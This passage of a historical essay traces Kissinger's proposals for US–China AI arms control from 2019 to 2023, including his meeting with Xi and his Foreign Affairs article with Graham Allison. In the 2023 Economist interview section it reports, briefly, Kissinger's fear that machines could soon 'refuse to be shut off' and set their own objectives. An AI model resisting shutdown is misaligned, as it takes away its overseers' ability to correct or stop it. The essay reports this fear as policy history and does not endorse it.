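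The joint essay also contained Kissinger's first published argument about AI and arms control, which was pessimistic. Cold War agreements worked because each government knew roughly what the other had. But if an AI system running secret simulations found a new tactic or a new way to combine weapons, a government that described the discovery in negotiations would lose the advantage of secrecy. "Adversaries' ignorance of AI-developed configurations will become a strategic advantage," the three wrote. Both governments would therefore have reason to hide what they had, and a government that could not judge its rival's strength might attack first out of fear. They left open whether weapons of unknown power would make war more or less likely. The most concrete safeguard they suggested was the ability to disconnect an AI system from the network it runs on.

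The 1972 agreements never required Washington or Moscow to reveal tactics or war plans, only to leave launchers where satellites could count them. Secrecy would be a greater obstacle to a treaty limiting what military AI systems can do than to one keeping AI out of a particular task, such as ordering a nuclear launch. Even a ban of that kind would need a means of verification, and the essay offered none.

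### The Beijing forum of November 2019

On 5 November 2019 Kissinger spoke in Washington at a conference of Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Later that month he joined Schmidt and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, for a session on AI at the New Economy Forum in Beijing, a conference for business leaders and officials.

Fu recalls in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* that Kissinger had asked to take part in the session. He told the audience that AI would transform human life, that nobody yet knew how, and that technologists and policy experts had to work on the question together. Fu asked whether China and the United States would cooperate or use technology to weaken each other. Kissinger answered by asking whether the two countries were becoming true adversaries. If they were, he said, they would compete everywhere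 and divide the world.

In Fu's account, Kissinger does not propose limits on AI weapons or talks between the two governments. She wrote it about six years after the event, and much of the article defends Chinese policy. She also had a stake in the subject, because the Tsinghua University centre she founded had begun a project on AI weapons with the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, the month before the forum. But she had no obvious reason to make his remarks vaguer than they were. Her account is good evidence that well-connected people in Beijing knew of his interest in AI almost four years before he met Xi in 2023.

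In an interview with a German newspaper at 97, Kissinger said he wanted the United States to maintain a high level of performance in AI while keeping competition with China from becoming an all-out high-tech conflict (Zheng, *Kissinger warns China and US to guard against all-out artificial intelligence conflict*). He thought that Americans who wanted to confront China at every level would produce "a maximum of resistance". He had also sought to limit competition with the Soviet Union.

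### How arms control became the model, 2021–2022

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher set out the security argument at length in their book *The Age of AI* (2021). Fu summarises it as a warning that AI could make cyber and nuclear weapons more destructive and, by acting in ways people cannot follow, make it harder for governments to read each other's intentions. A missile factory leaves physical traces, but people can develop and run an AI program on any networked computer, so inspectors would have little to look for. The three did not think anyone could or should halt AI. They wanted a more sophisticated strategic framework than the one for nuclear weapons, and asked the United States and China to begin talking about cyber weapons and AI at several levels, so that each would at least learn the other's vocabulary and red lines.

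In the interview with TIME that accompanied the book, Kissinger said that when he was a graduate student, concerned professors from Harvard, MIT and Caltech met on most Saturday afternoons to discuss nuclear weapons, and "they came up with the arms-control idea". With those meetings as his model, he now wanted "a number of little groups that ask questions" about AI. Schmidt hoped to organise some of them and connect them with existing groups, including several he knew of in China.

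The two men also warned that an attack directed by AI might unfold faster than a human commander can analyse it, which gives the defender a reason to automate the response. But an automatic system may act on a judgement that no commander would have made. Schmidt proposed that the major powers agree on limits to how fast such systems operate, and said that they were not discussing the matter at all. Kissinger compared the danger to 1914, when the great powers had tuned their mobilisation plans so finely that none could stop without putting itself at a disadvantage. Unlike the generals of 1914, he added, commanders would also face the risk that an AI weapon sent against one target might choose another as a better fit for its instructions.

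Schelling and Kissinger had the same fear of surprise attack around 1960, but leaders would now have less time to decide. Schmidt's speed limit would be hard to enforce because a government could remove a delay from its software without any visible sign.

A year later Kissinger addressed the proposal to Biden and Xi. On 16 November 2022, two days after the two had met in Bali, he spoke by video at a forum at Washington National Cathedral. The organisers expected him to discuss philosophy, and their announcement credited him with asking whether the age of AI was the end of the Age of Reason (Washington National Cathedral, 2022). He spoke instead about war, according to the columnist David Ignatius, whose parents the forum is named after. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*, Ignatius wrote that Kissinger described AI as the new frontier of arms control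 and said that without limits it would be "simply a mad race for some catastrophe".

Kissinger suggested that Biden tell Xi that the two of them could destroy the world by their decisions on AI-driven warfare and that neither could gain a one-sided advantage from it. The two leaders would then agree on a first principle, "that we will not fight a high-tech war against each other". Each government would create a small institution to inform its leader about the dangers, and the two institutions would stay in touch.

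The pledge was the weaker half of this plan. It closely resembled the 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Kissinger had negotiated and later dismissed as having achieved little. The small institutions were more practical, because each government could set one up without trusting the other, and they could start work before anyone had decided what to limit. Ignatius pointed out a difficulty with both. China had long refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons, and US officials expected it to keep refusing until its arsenal matched the American and Russian ones. Chinese leaders might take the same view of AI as long as they thought they were behind.

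Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, was also on the panel, and Ignatius reported that she shared Kissinger's concerns. So a White House official knew of his proposal a year before Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI, though that does not show that anyone in the administration acted on it.

### The interviews of spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the cathedral forum, and AI was soon in the news everywhere. In February 2023 Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher warned in *The Wall Street Journal* that even the makers of such systems did not fully know what the systems could do. Bove (2023), in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*, reported on Kissinger's CBS interview of 7 May. Kissinger said he was "trying to do what I did with respect to nuclear weapons", by which he meant calling attention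 to their importance. In making the comparison, he left out that his first book on nuclear weapons had recommended using them in limited wars. He also said that AI was "a totally new problem intellectually", because in earlier arms races one could at least develop plausible theories of how to win.

The interviewer, Ted Koppel, challenged the American promise to keep AI under human control as impossible in practice. Kissinger called it "a highly desirable objective" but doubted that people could keep up with the speed of AI. *Henry Kissinger On A Potential Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* (WNU Editor, 2023) reprints this part of the interview. After Kissinger's death, Koppel wrote that his friend had considered AI the greatest challenge to human survival.

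Kissinger gave a much fuller version of his plan in late April, in more than eight hours of conversation, which The Economist published on 17 May as *A conversation with Henry Kissinger* (2023). He thought the United States and China were heading for confrontation and the dispute over Taiwan made this more dangerous, but that they could still coexist without the threat of all-out war. He proposed that the two presidents meet and, before listing any grievances, agree that their countries were the two greatest dangers to peace. Each would appoint a small group of advisers with rapid access to the other group. The presidents would then meet once or twice a year to review the advisers' work.

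When the journalists asked where the presidents should start, Kissinger said they should lower the rhetoric on Taiwan, without announcing it. He also said they should begin exchanges about the effects of new technology and take "baby steps towards arms control", with each government giving the other "controllable material" on what its latest technology could do. He did not explain "controllable", but if he meant information that the other government could check, he was proposing a modest first form of verification.

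The suggestion conflicts with his 2019 argument. If secrecy about AI is a military advantage, neither government will want to show the other its new capabilities. Kissinger recalled how strong such resistance had been during arms control talks in Moscow. Brezhnev had proposed to hand technical questions to his minister of production. As soon as Kissinger began to discuss what the weapons could do, the minister made so much noise that his colleagues took him out of the room. When they brought him back, he did it again. The Americans wondered whether even the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had known what his country's weapons could do.

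Kissinger saw a further obstacle with AI. The engineers who built large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, had set out to make office tools and produced something that understood more than they had planned. A government could hardly explain the consequences of a technology to a rival while its own experts were still discovering them. The two governments could get around both problems by exchanging information about accidents and shared dangers before discussing weapons, but Kissinger did not distinguish between these subjects.

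He suggested that the American group include an academic, someone from the technology industry such as Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and William Burns, then director of the Central Intelligence Agency. He expected AI to become increasingly dangerous within five years, especially in combination with the other causes of conflict. He also returned to the idea of machines with purposes of their own, which the 2019 essay had set aside. He thought a point where machines "can refuse to be shut off" was within reach, and said he was relying on scientists who knew more than he did.

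Kissinger himself raised the main objection opponents would make, which was that the Chinese would collect more information than they gave and use it to their advantage. He admitted that the dialogue might fail, and said that the United States therefore had to stay strong enough to survive the failure. This answer is reasonable for a conversation between advisers, which a government can break off with little harm, but less convincing for an exchange of technical material, because nobody can take back what the other side has learned.

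AI was only one part of this programme. At The Economic Club of New York (2023) on 23 May, four days before his hundredth birthday, Kissinger spoke at length about Taiwan, Ukraine and the opening to China. He cited "the development of technology" and climate as fields where Washington and Beijing might reach some understanding, but did not mention AI by name. His central aim was to prevent a war between the two countries. He thought AI made that danger more urgent, and it also gave the two presidents a subject of common interest.

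Kissinger's proposed remedy had changed less than his argument for it. In 2018 he wanted a commission of eminent thinkers, in 2021 small groups of scholars and technologists, and in 2023 two small teams of presidential advisers. He had seen small groups succeed before, first in the seminars that produced the theory of arms control and then in his private channel to the Soviet ambassador. His 2023 proposal added that Washington and Beijing would each appoint a group and that the two groups would talk to each other.

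### Three days in Beijing, 18–20 July 2023

Two months later Kissinger flew to Beijing. Gan's *Xi hails 'old friend' Kissinger during meeting* called it a surprise visit. Eurasia Magazine's *Hundred-year-old Kissinger met Xi Jinping on China trip* (2023) described it as a private trip to understand the thinking of China's leaders, and said he would then share his impressions with the US government. He had no power to negotiate. In April he had told The Economist that no president could now send an envoy with the authority he had in 1971 to settle matters on the spot.

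On Tuesday 18 July, Kissinger held his first reported meeting, with the defence minister, General Li Shangfu. China had suspended high-level military contacts with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Li had also refused to meet the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, in protest at American sanctions on him over purchases of Russian arms. According to The Washington Times (2023), Kissinger told Li that the two countries should "eliminate misunderstandings, coexist peacefully and avoid confrontation", and urged the two armed forces to resume communication, which the Biden administration had also been requesting. Global Times' *Wang Yi meets Kissinger, saying US' China policy needs Kissinger's diplomatic wisdom* (2023) reported that Li replied in general terms that China's peaceful development was a blessing to the world and that the United States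 should make the right strategic judgement.

On Wednesday 19 July, Kissinger met Wang Yi, who ran the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. Wang said that American policy needed "Kissinger's diplomatic wisdom and Nixon's political courage". He said it was impossible to transform or contain China, and asked the United States to oppose Taiwanese independence openly. Kissinger replied that the two countries should treat each other as equals and stay in contact. He said he held no public office but supported both sides' recent efforts to improve relations. According to the last sentence of the Global Times report, the two men also discussed AI and the Ukraine crisis.

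On Thursday 20 July, Xi received Kissinger at the Diaoyutai State Guesthouse, in Villa No. 5, where Kissinger had met Zhou Enlai in 1971. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that Xi saw special significance in "the two 100s", Kissinger's age and his more than one hundred visits to China. Xi recalled the choice Mao, Zhou, Nixon and Kissinger had made 52 years earlier and said the two countries were again at a crossroads. He hoped that Kissinger and other "visionary people" in the United States would help put relations back on the right track. Kissinger thanked him for the choice of villa and promised to keep working for understanding between the two peoples. Wang Yi was present.

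### Why Beijing welcomed him and how Washington responded

Beijing used the arrangements to send a message. When Secretary of State Blinken came in June, Xi sat at the head of a table with the American delegation along one side. Kissinger and Xi sat on the same level across a small tea table, a contrast CNN noted in a report summarised in Newser's *Kissinger Gets a Warm Welcome From Xi Jinping*. Biden's climate envoy, John Kerry, was in Beijing for talks that week but did not see Xi. A picture published by Caixin Global shows that state television covered Kissinger's meeting with Li, so the Chinese public could watch the defence minister talk to a private American while he was refusing to see his official counterpart.

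Beijing had a practical reason for this. The United States had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and was preparing limits on American investment in Chinese AI, quantum computing and semiconductor companies. Zhu Feng, a professor of international relations at Nanjing University, told The San Juan Daily Star that the visit reflected Beijing's anxiety about how to persuade the American policy elite to reduce its "strategic suppression of China". Kissinger was the most famous of the few people in Washington who still argued for accommodation with China.

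The warm reception is therefore poor evidence of interest in his ideas about AI, since Beijing would have had the same reasons to welcome him if he had never written about the subject. Chinese officials did have a reason to discuss AI with an influential American, because the restrictions on chips and investment were aimed partly at AI. But they wanted Washington to relax those restrictions, which Kissinger's proposals for small expert groups did not address.

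The US government distanced itself from the visit, which the State Department's spokesman called private. John Kirby, the National Security Council spokesman, said it was unfortunate that a private citizen could talk to China's defence minister when the US government could not, but that officials looked forward to hearing what Kissinger had learned. Neither spokesman is on record as connecting the trip with AI.

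### What the Chinese accounts include and omit

The published record of the three meetings comes almost entirely from the Chinese side, but it can be checked against another source in one place. Hong Kong Free Press' *China's leader Xi Jinping hails old friend Henry Kissinger in Beijing meeting* (2023) quotes Kissinger as telling Xi that US–China relations would be "central to the peace in the world" and to social progress in both countries. The Chinese foreign ministry paraphrases him as saying that the relationship is vital to peace and prosperity in both countries and the world. The two versions are similar enough to suggest that the ministry did not invent what it attributed to him.

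The Chinese accounts' selection of Kissinger's remarks is harder to trust. In them, he calls one China a serious American commitment, which he believes the United States will not betray, and tells Xi that he understands how important the principle is to Beijing. Two months earlier, at The Economic Club of New York, he had said that under the 1972 bargain the United States did not challenge the claim that there was one China, but also stated its opposition to any attempt to take Taiwan by force. He had added that the arrangement allowed Taiwan to receive American military aid. Neither the opposition to force nor the military aid appears in the Chinese accounts. Kissinger may have tactfully left them out in Beijing, or his hosts may have left them out of their summaries.

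The treatment of AI differs between the second and third days. For the meeting with Wang, Global Times details both men's positions on Taiwan but says only that they exchanged views on AI. Diplomats use this phrase to confirm that a subject came up without disclosing what anyone said. The report does not show which of them raised AI, how long they spent on it, or whether they discussed military risks, commercial competition or American export controls. Kissinger probably had more to say about AI than Wang did, given how often he had spoken about it in the preceding months.

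The foreign ministry's account of the meeting with Xi mentions neither AI nor Ukraine, though the closing sentence of the account of the meeting with Wang the day before mentioned both. The simplest explanation is that the ministry kept Xi's readout to broad principles and left particular subjects to the lower-level meeting. Political sensitivity is a less likely explanation, because Chinese state media had openly reported the day before that AI was discussed. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that Xi and Kissinger did not discuss AI.

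### Did Kissinger raise AI with Xi?

A limited English-language search found no first-hand statement that he did, whether from Kissinger himself, his staff, Schmidt, Allison or the Chinese participants. Chinese-language memoirs or interviews may contain one, and any record the two governments kept of the conversation remains closed.

The closest thing to a first-hand statement comes from before the trip. In April 2023 Kissinger told The Economist that he had already presented his plan for the two presidents to American leaders and to "people in China with access to their leaders". He was describing the joint declaration, the groups of advisers and the regular meetings, and brought up arms control for new technology only later, in answer to another question. The remark shows that he had been promoting a US–China dialogue through Chinese contacts before July. AI may well have been part of what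 he told them, but the remark does not confirm it.

*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger 2023), which Kissinger wrote with Allison that October, mentions discussions with "key scientists in both governments" but no conversation about AI with Xi. A report that Xi was willing to negotiate would have strengthened the article, which called on him to do so. But Kissinger hoped to keep his access to Chinese leaders and would have been unlikely to publish what one of them had told him in private. He was still talking to Chinese experts that autumn, including the scholar Wang Jisi in October.

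The Nixon Foundation's *Building a Roadmap for Navigating AI* (2025) goes further than any of these sources. In its summary of a talk Schmidt gave in March 2025, it reports that Kissinger, at 100, was "carrying out diplomatic efforts" to start AI arms limitation talks between the United States and China. Schmidt was in a position to know, but the sentence is the foundation's own and mentions neither Xi nor the July visit. The foundation also had a reason to present Kissinger's last journey as diplomacy, because it exists to honour Nixon, whom Kissinger served.

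Kissinger probably wanted to raise AI with Xi. He had been suggesting words for Biden to use with Xi since the previous November, and AI had come up in his meeting with Wang the day before. There is no record of whether he raised it in the villa. Even if he didn't, Xi could have learned his views from Wang, who attended both meetings and reported to Xi.

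## October 2023: what the article with Graham Allison proposed

*Foreign Affairs* published "The Path to AI Arms Control" by Kissinger and Graham Allison on 13 October 2023, twelve weeks after the meeting with Xi and less than seven weeks before Kissinger died. His earlier remarks on AI and China were scattered across speeches and interviews, and the article set out the case in order. He and Allison had spent two years discussing the subject with a group of unnamed technology leaders. They concluded that governments had to act before anyone could be sure how dangerous AI was, and revise their decisions as they learned more.

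After 1945 the United States tried to place the atomic bomb under a world authority and failed. It later agreed with the Soviet Union on narrower limits that served both countries. Kissinger and Allison drew on this history to argue that the United States and China should start with similarly narrow limits on AI, and they ended with a proposal for a summit.

### The plan that failed in 1946

A committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and a panel of consultants whose leading physicist was Robert Oppenheimer devised the world authority. Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, added penalties to their plan and presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium supplies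 onwards, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognise cheating.

This monopoly was meant to make inspection easier. If only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, any such plant run by anyone else would be a violation in itself, and inspectors would not have to judge its owners' intentions. Baruch listed five offences, including illegal possession of a bomb and interference with the authority, and insisted that no country could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working.

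Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later that governments should ban the bomb first and discuss controls afterwards, the reverse of Baruch's order. He also refused to give up the veto. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". The commission approved Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

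Kissinger and Allison took the episode as proof that great powers will not hand a decisive weapon to a higher authority. Soviet documents support them. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko, who judged forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Stalin approved adding international inspection to the Soviet proposal in November 1946, but only after the Americans had attacked its absence, and his approval does not show that he thought an agreement was possible.

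But the plan had other weaknesses. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that it began with a survey of Soviet resources, so Moscow would have revealed secrets while the United States still had its bombs and could withdraw. They add that by mid-1946 the US administration had lost hope and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating for propaganda. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. A single case with so many causes cannot show that sovereignty alone would have defeated a better plan.

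The article also blurs a difference that matters for its proposal. According to the article, Acheson "essentially agreed" with Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, who had suggested sharing control of the bomb with the Soviet Union and Britain. But Stimson (1945) argued in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* against starting with an international body. He wanted the United States to make a direct offer to Moscow, backed by Britain. Under his plan, all three governments would stop making bombs, the United States would impound those it had, and none of the three would use one unless all agreed. France and China would join later, and the United Nations last. He called the direct approach the most important point in his programme, because he expected the Soviet government to dismiss the "loose debates" of a large conference.

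Acheson and Baruch took the matter to the United Nations instead. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that Oppenheimer later criticised Washington for relying on a forum without real diplomatic power instead of engaging the Soviet leadership directly. The failure of 1946 is therefore evidence against Baruch's method but little evidence about Stimson's. Kissinger and Allison wanted the two leading powers to talk first and the rest of the world to join later, which is much closer to Stimson's method.

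### The limits that rivals did accept

The article's more hopeful history begins after 1949, when both the United States and the Soviet Union had the bomb. Kissinger and Allison wrote that the two governments found "islands of shared interests" while each was still racing for superiority. Both wanted to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Each also wanted to keep the other's weapons away from terrorists and rebellious officers, so both had reason to explain how they guarded their own. American engineers had invented permissive action links, electronic locks that keep a warhead from working without the right code, and the United States was safer if Soviet warheads had something similar.

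Mutual assured destruction gave Washington and Moscow a further reason for restraint. By the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. Both governments tried to escape this vulnerability but failed. Over the following decades they stopped testing in the atmosphere, limited missile defences, abolished intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and cut long-range forces under treaties signed in 1991 and 2010.

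Kissinger and Allison cited the 1987 and 2010 treaties as achievements but did not mention the setbacks to either. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* notes that the United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 and that Russia suspended its part in the 2010 treaty in 2023, the year the article appeared. The limits were still useful for decades, but a government deciding whether to copy them would want to know how they ended.

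### Why they rejected a pause, a ban and a world body

Kissinger and Allison dismissed three rival proposals from the spring of 2023 in one paragraph. They attributed the call for a six-month pause to Elon Musk, the call to abolish AI to the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the call for a global governing body to the psychologist Gary Marcus. They wrote that all three repeated failed ideas from the nuclear era, because each would make leading states "subordinate their own sovereignty". They argued that no great power had ever declined to develop a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival, and that even Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons although the United States had promised to defend them.

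The nearest exception came in 1969, while Kissinger was in office, when Nixon renounced biological weapons. By then the United States had already developed them and had nuclear weapons to rely on. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but secretly enlarged its programme.

The rule, applied strictly, would also cast doubt on arms control for AI. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from a similar observation about AI and state power and rejects such arms control entirely. Kissinger and Allison could avoid that conclusion because the treaties they admired had restricted particular weapons and left the United States and the Soviet Union with nuclear arsenals. They thought the United States and China would keep developing AI but might still agree to avoid its most dangerous uses.

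Their objection applies better to some of the three proposals than to others. The pause came from an open letter that Musk signed, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories did not. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other research could continue and that systems already on the market could stay in use. A country could therefore delay a few training runs for six months without giving up AI. The objection is stronger against the letter's demand that the pause be verifiable and include "all key actors", which would have required Chinese cooperation. The letter did not explain how to obtain it.

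Yudkowsky asked for much more in TIME, where he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. He wanted states to track every sale of graphics processors (the kind of chip used for training), cap the computing power of any training run and lower the cap over time. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of these chips, the others should be willing to bomb it. This plan plainly requires states to give up control over a technology they think vital, though "abolish" is a loose description of a halt to large-scale training. Yudkowsky wrote soon afterwards that he did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

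The objection is weakest against Marcus. In *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, he and Anka Reuel proposed what he described in Communications of the ACM as a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency, supported by governments, companies and universities. Wright (2023) reported in *The world's very big AI test* that the agency might be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, or on the milder International Civil Aviation Organization. Neither body took a technology away from its members.

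Kissinger and Allison ended by recommending an agency comparable to the IAEA. They differed from Marcus mainly in wanting national measures and talks between Washington and Beijing to come first. Three founders of OpenAI had already proposed an IAEA for superintelligence that spring, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon supported the idea, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts.

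### Companies, software and speed

Kissinger and Allison thought the differences between AI and nuclear weapons were "at least as significant as the similarities," and they named three.

Governments had led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies were leading in AI, and no government effort came close. Kissinger and Allison argued that these companies were competing so fiercely that they were bound to give too little weight to national interests when deciding which risks to take. But they credited many of the companies with writing their own rules for assessing risk, and seven with making joint safety pledges at the White House in July 2023.

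The second difference they saw between AI and nuclear weapons was that AI is digital. Making a bomb takes enrichment plants and other large installations, and bombs can be counted. They wrote that restraint had developed where each side could verify what the other was doing. They thought AI's main advances happened in people's minds and that its deployment was difficult to observe.

This exaggerates the problem, because they also wrote that only two countries had the mass computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. That capacity consists of specialised chips in large buildings, which can in principle be counted. They asked an American commission to keep assessing how much computing power training required. But they did not consider using chips to check an agreement with China, although Yudkowsky's plan, which they rejected, relied on doing so.

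Kissinger and Allison also argued that AI was advancing and spreading too fast for long negotiations. They said restraints had to be in place before countries built AI into their security systems and before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts expected within five years, or by about 2028. In 2018, Kissinger had asserted that machines were already setting their own objectives.

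If long negotiations are impossible, much of the nuclear precedent is of little use. Nearly eighteen years passed between Hiroshima and the ban on atmospheric tests, and the SALT negotiations took two and a half years. The informal precedents would still apply, such as the understanding not to interfere with each other's surveillance and the conversations about how to guard weapons.

Zaidi and Dafoe had already listed seven differences between AI and nuclear technology, including private leadership of AI development and harder verification. Their list also included a difference that Kissinger and Allison left out, which is that nobody can yet see a point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. More nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, and mutual assured destruction depended on that limit.

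### Two AI superpowers and a narrow window

Kissinger and Allison's proposal for a summit depends on their claim that, in October 2023, only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to build advanced AI. They named Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as the companies building Chinese counterparts to ChatGPT. They conceded that China was behind in making advanced chips and that its political system created particular difficulties for AI, but thought the country had what it needed to advance quickly.

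Two governments can reach an agreement more easily than twenty, and two that control a technology can also slow its spread. Allison later explained that each superpower would have liked to be the only one with nuclear weapons but, failing that, preferred two owners to several, so both worked to keep others out. The window for an agreement on AI is narrow because this motive helps only while there are two owners. Once other countries or small groups can build dangerous systems, a bargain between Washington and Beijing no longer covers them.

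This was hard to apply to 2023. By the time the United States and the Soviet Union sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, Washington had long since lost any hope of a nuclear monopoly. In 2023 it was restricting China's access to advanced chips, which suggests that it was still trying to stay well ahead of its only rival. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, a reply to the article, asked whether Washington could recruit Beijing to stop the spread of a technology while trying to keep that technology from China. Kissinger and Allison mentioned China's lag in chips but not the American controls that were meant to prolong it.

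### What they asked for, and from whom

The proposals are scattered through the second half of the article. In order, they are:

| Addressee | Proposal |
|---|---|
| AI companies and research groups | Set up internal groups to analyse the human and geopolitical implications of their work |
| The US president and Congress | Create a national commission of non-partisan former leaders from business, Congress, the military and intelligence |
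| The national commission | Draft mandatory safeguards, including continuous assessment of the compute needed to train models such as GPT-4, and tests for extreme risks before companies release a model |
| Biden and Xi | Talk privately about AI arms control, perhaps around the November summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) in San Francisco |
| Biden and Xi | Create an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists and others who have thought about the subject |
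| Scientists and members of national commissions | Hold a dialogue among the countries developing large AI models |
| Governments, starting with those that have advanced AI programmes | Negotiate an international framework and an agency comparable to the IAEA |

The tests before release come closest to a binding rule, but they would apply only to companies under American law. Kissinger and Allison did not define an extreme risk, choose who would run the tests or explain what should happen to a model that failed. Their example of a successful commission was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had chaired, though they did not mention this. Its 2021 recommendations had influenced the US military and intelligence agencies.

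Kissinger and Allison suggested three topics for the conversation between the presidents. Each leader would explain how he personally judged the risks of AI, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it was making sure that its companies did not export risks. The last is close to nonproliferation. All three topics involve sharing information rather than making commitments. They did not include the pledge not to fight a high-tech war, which Kissinger had wanted Biden to offer Xi in November 2022.

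The topics also avoid the problem of military secrecy, which Kissinger had raised in 2019. A president can describe safeguards without disclosing capabilities, just as an engineer can say that a warhead has a lock without explaining how the warhead works. Kissinger and Allison were asking for less than the exchange of technical material that Kissinger had wanted in April. They did not explain the change, but the new request was easier to grant.

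The proposal for an advisory group is less clear. Biden and Xi were supposed to create it, yet it was modelled on Track II diplomacy, in which private experts meet unofficially. A group set up by two presidents would be effectively official, so its members might speak less freely than private experts, though each president would have more reason to listen to them. The plan Kissinger gave The Economist in April was clearer, with each president appointing his own advisers. In October he and Allison put scientists at the centre, which suits a subject that few diplomats understood.

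### A plan for talks

Arms control treaties normally state what each party must not do, how the others will check and what happens if someone cheats. Kissinger and Allison named no weapon, model or capability for the United States and China to limit, and they proposed no threshold, method of verification or penalty. Baruch's plan had all of these except a numerical threshold, which it did not need because it proposed a monopoly. Kissinger's scheme of 1957 and the ABM Treaty of 1972 both set numerical limits. The pause letter of March 2023 used GPT-4 as its threshold. Kissinger and Allison mentioned GPT-4 only as an example of a model whose computing needs the commission should assess.

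The gap is clearest on military uses, which readers would expect "arms control" to cover. Kissinger and Allison asked at the start whether AI could erode nuclear deterrence, but never proposed that people should keep control of the decision to launch. Sullivan (2026) recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that Biden and Xi affirmed that principle in November 2024. It was an obvious proposal to make in 2023 as well, since both countries had nuclear weapons and neither would have had to slow its AI companies to agree to it.

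There are good reasons for leaving limits out of a first proposal. Kissinger and Allison admitted that nobody could yet answer the main questions about AI with confidence, and negotiators cannot easily cap something that nobody knows how to measure. A specific limit would also have given each government something to reject before the two leaders had met. The Baruch Plan was detailed, and it still failed. Schelling's broad conception of arms control also includes informal understandings, which usually begin with conversations like the one Kissinger and Allison suggested.

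Both governments could accept this proposal without changing what they were doing, so their acceptance would have been little evidence of their willingness to restrain themselves. The timetable is also a weakness. Kissinger and Allison warned that machines might set their own objectives within five years, yet they proposed a sequence of national measures, dialogue among scientists, formal negotiations and an international agency. Similar steps for nuclear weapons took much longer than that. The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed eleven years later.

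The proposed agency needed the most explanation. Summerscales describes the IAEA as a weaker version of the authority in the Baruch Plan, one that regulates and oversees nuclear material owned by others. By the 1950s uranium had proved more abundant than expected, so nobody could hope to control all the mines. The IAEA's inspectors can still measure the nuclear material in a plant. Kissinger and Allison had just described AI as conceptual and hard to observe, but they did not suggest what an AI agency's inspectors would measure.

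### Allison's version in 2024

Allison returned to the subject the following year, after Kissinger's death. *The National Insecurity of AI* presented his conclusions from a week of off-the-record discussions at the Aspen Strategy Group, a gathering of former officials and business leaders. He began by admitting that nobody knew how likely the worst risks were or what to do about them. He recommended the 1945–46 debates to his readers because the ablest people of that time had been just as confused.

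Allison defended talks with China more cautiously than he and Kissinger had in 2023. He reported that many American strategists thought such talks "a fool's errand", and answered them with the same history of shared interests, to which he added the ranking of monopoly, duopoly and oligopoly. He asked whether the two countries should "explore possibilities" for AI arms control, but again did not say what they might limit. He also gave more space to the rivalry. American security experts almost all agreed that the United States had to remain the leader in AI, and Xi had the same ambition for China. Allison expected both countries to compete for supremacy as hard as Washington and Moscow had.

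His view of the nuclear comparison had also shifted slightly. He now considered the differences between AI and nuclear weapons "more salient than the similarities", chiefly because private companies decided which models to train and which risks to accept. He called proposals to nationalise the leading AI companies "sheer fantasy" in the United States of 2024. He thought that, unless there was a major catastrophe, the government was unlikely to limit AI in the coming decade any more successfully than it had limited social media companies in the previous one.

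That forecast weakens the 2023 plan, which relied on Washington to impose mandatory safeguards at home while it talked to Beijing. Nixon could promise Brezhnev that the United States would build fewer interceptors because the US government owned them. If Allison was right about American politics, a president could describe the risks of AI to Xi but could promise very little about the models that American companies would train.

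## 2023–2026: does the nuclear model fit AI?

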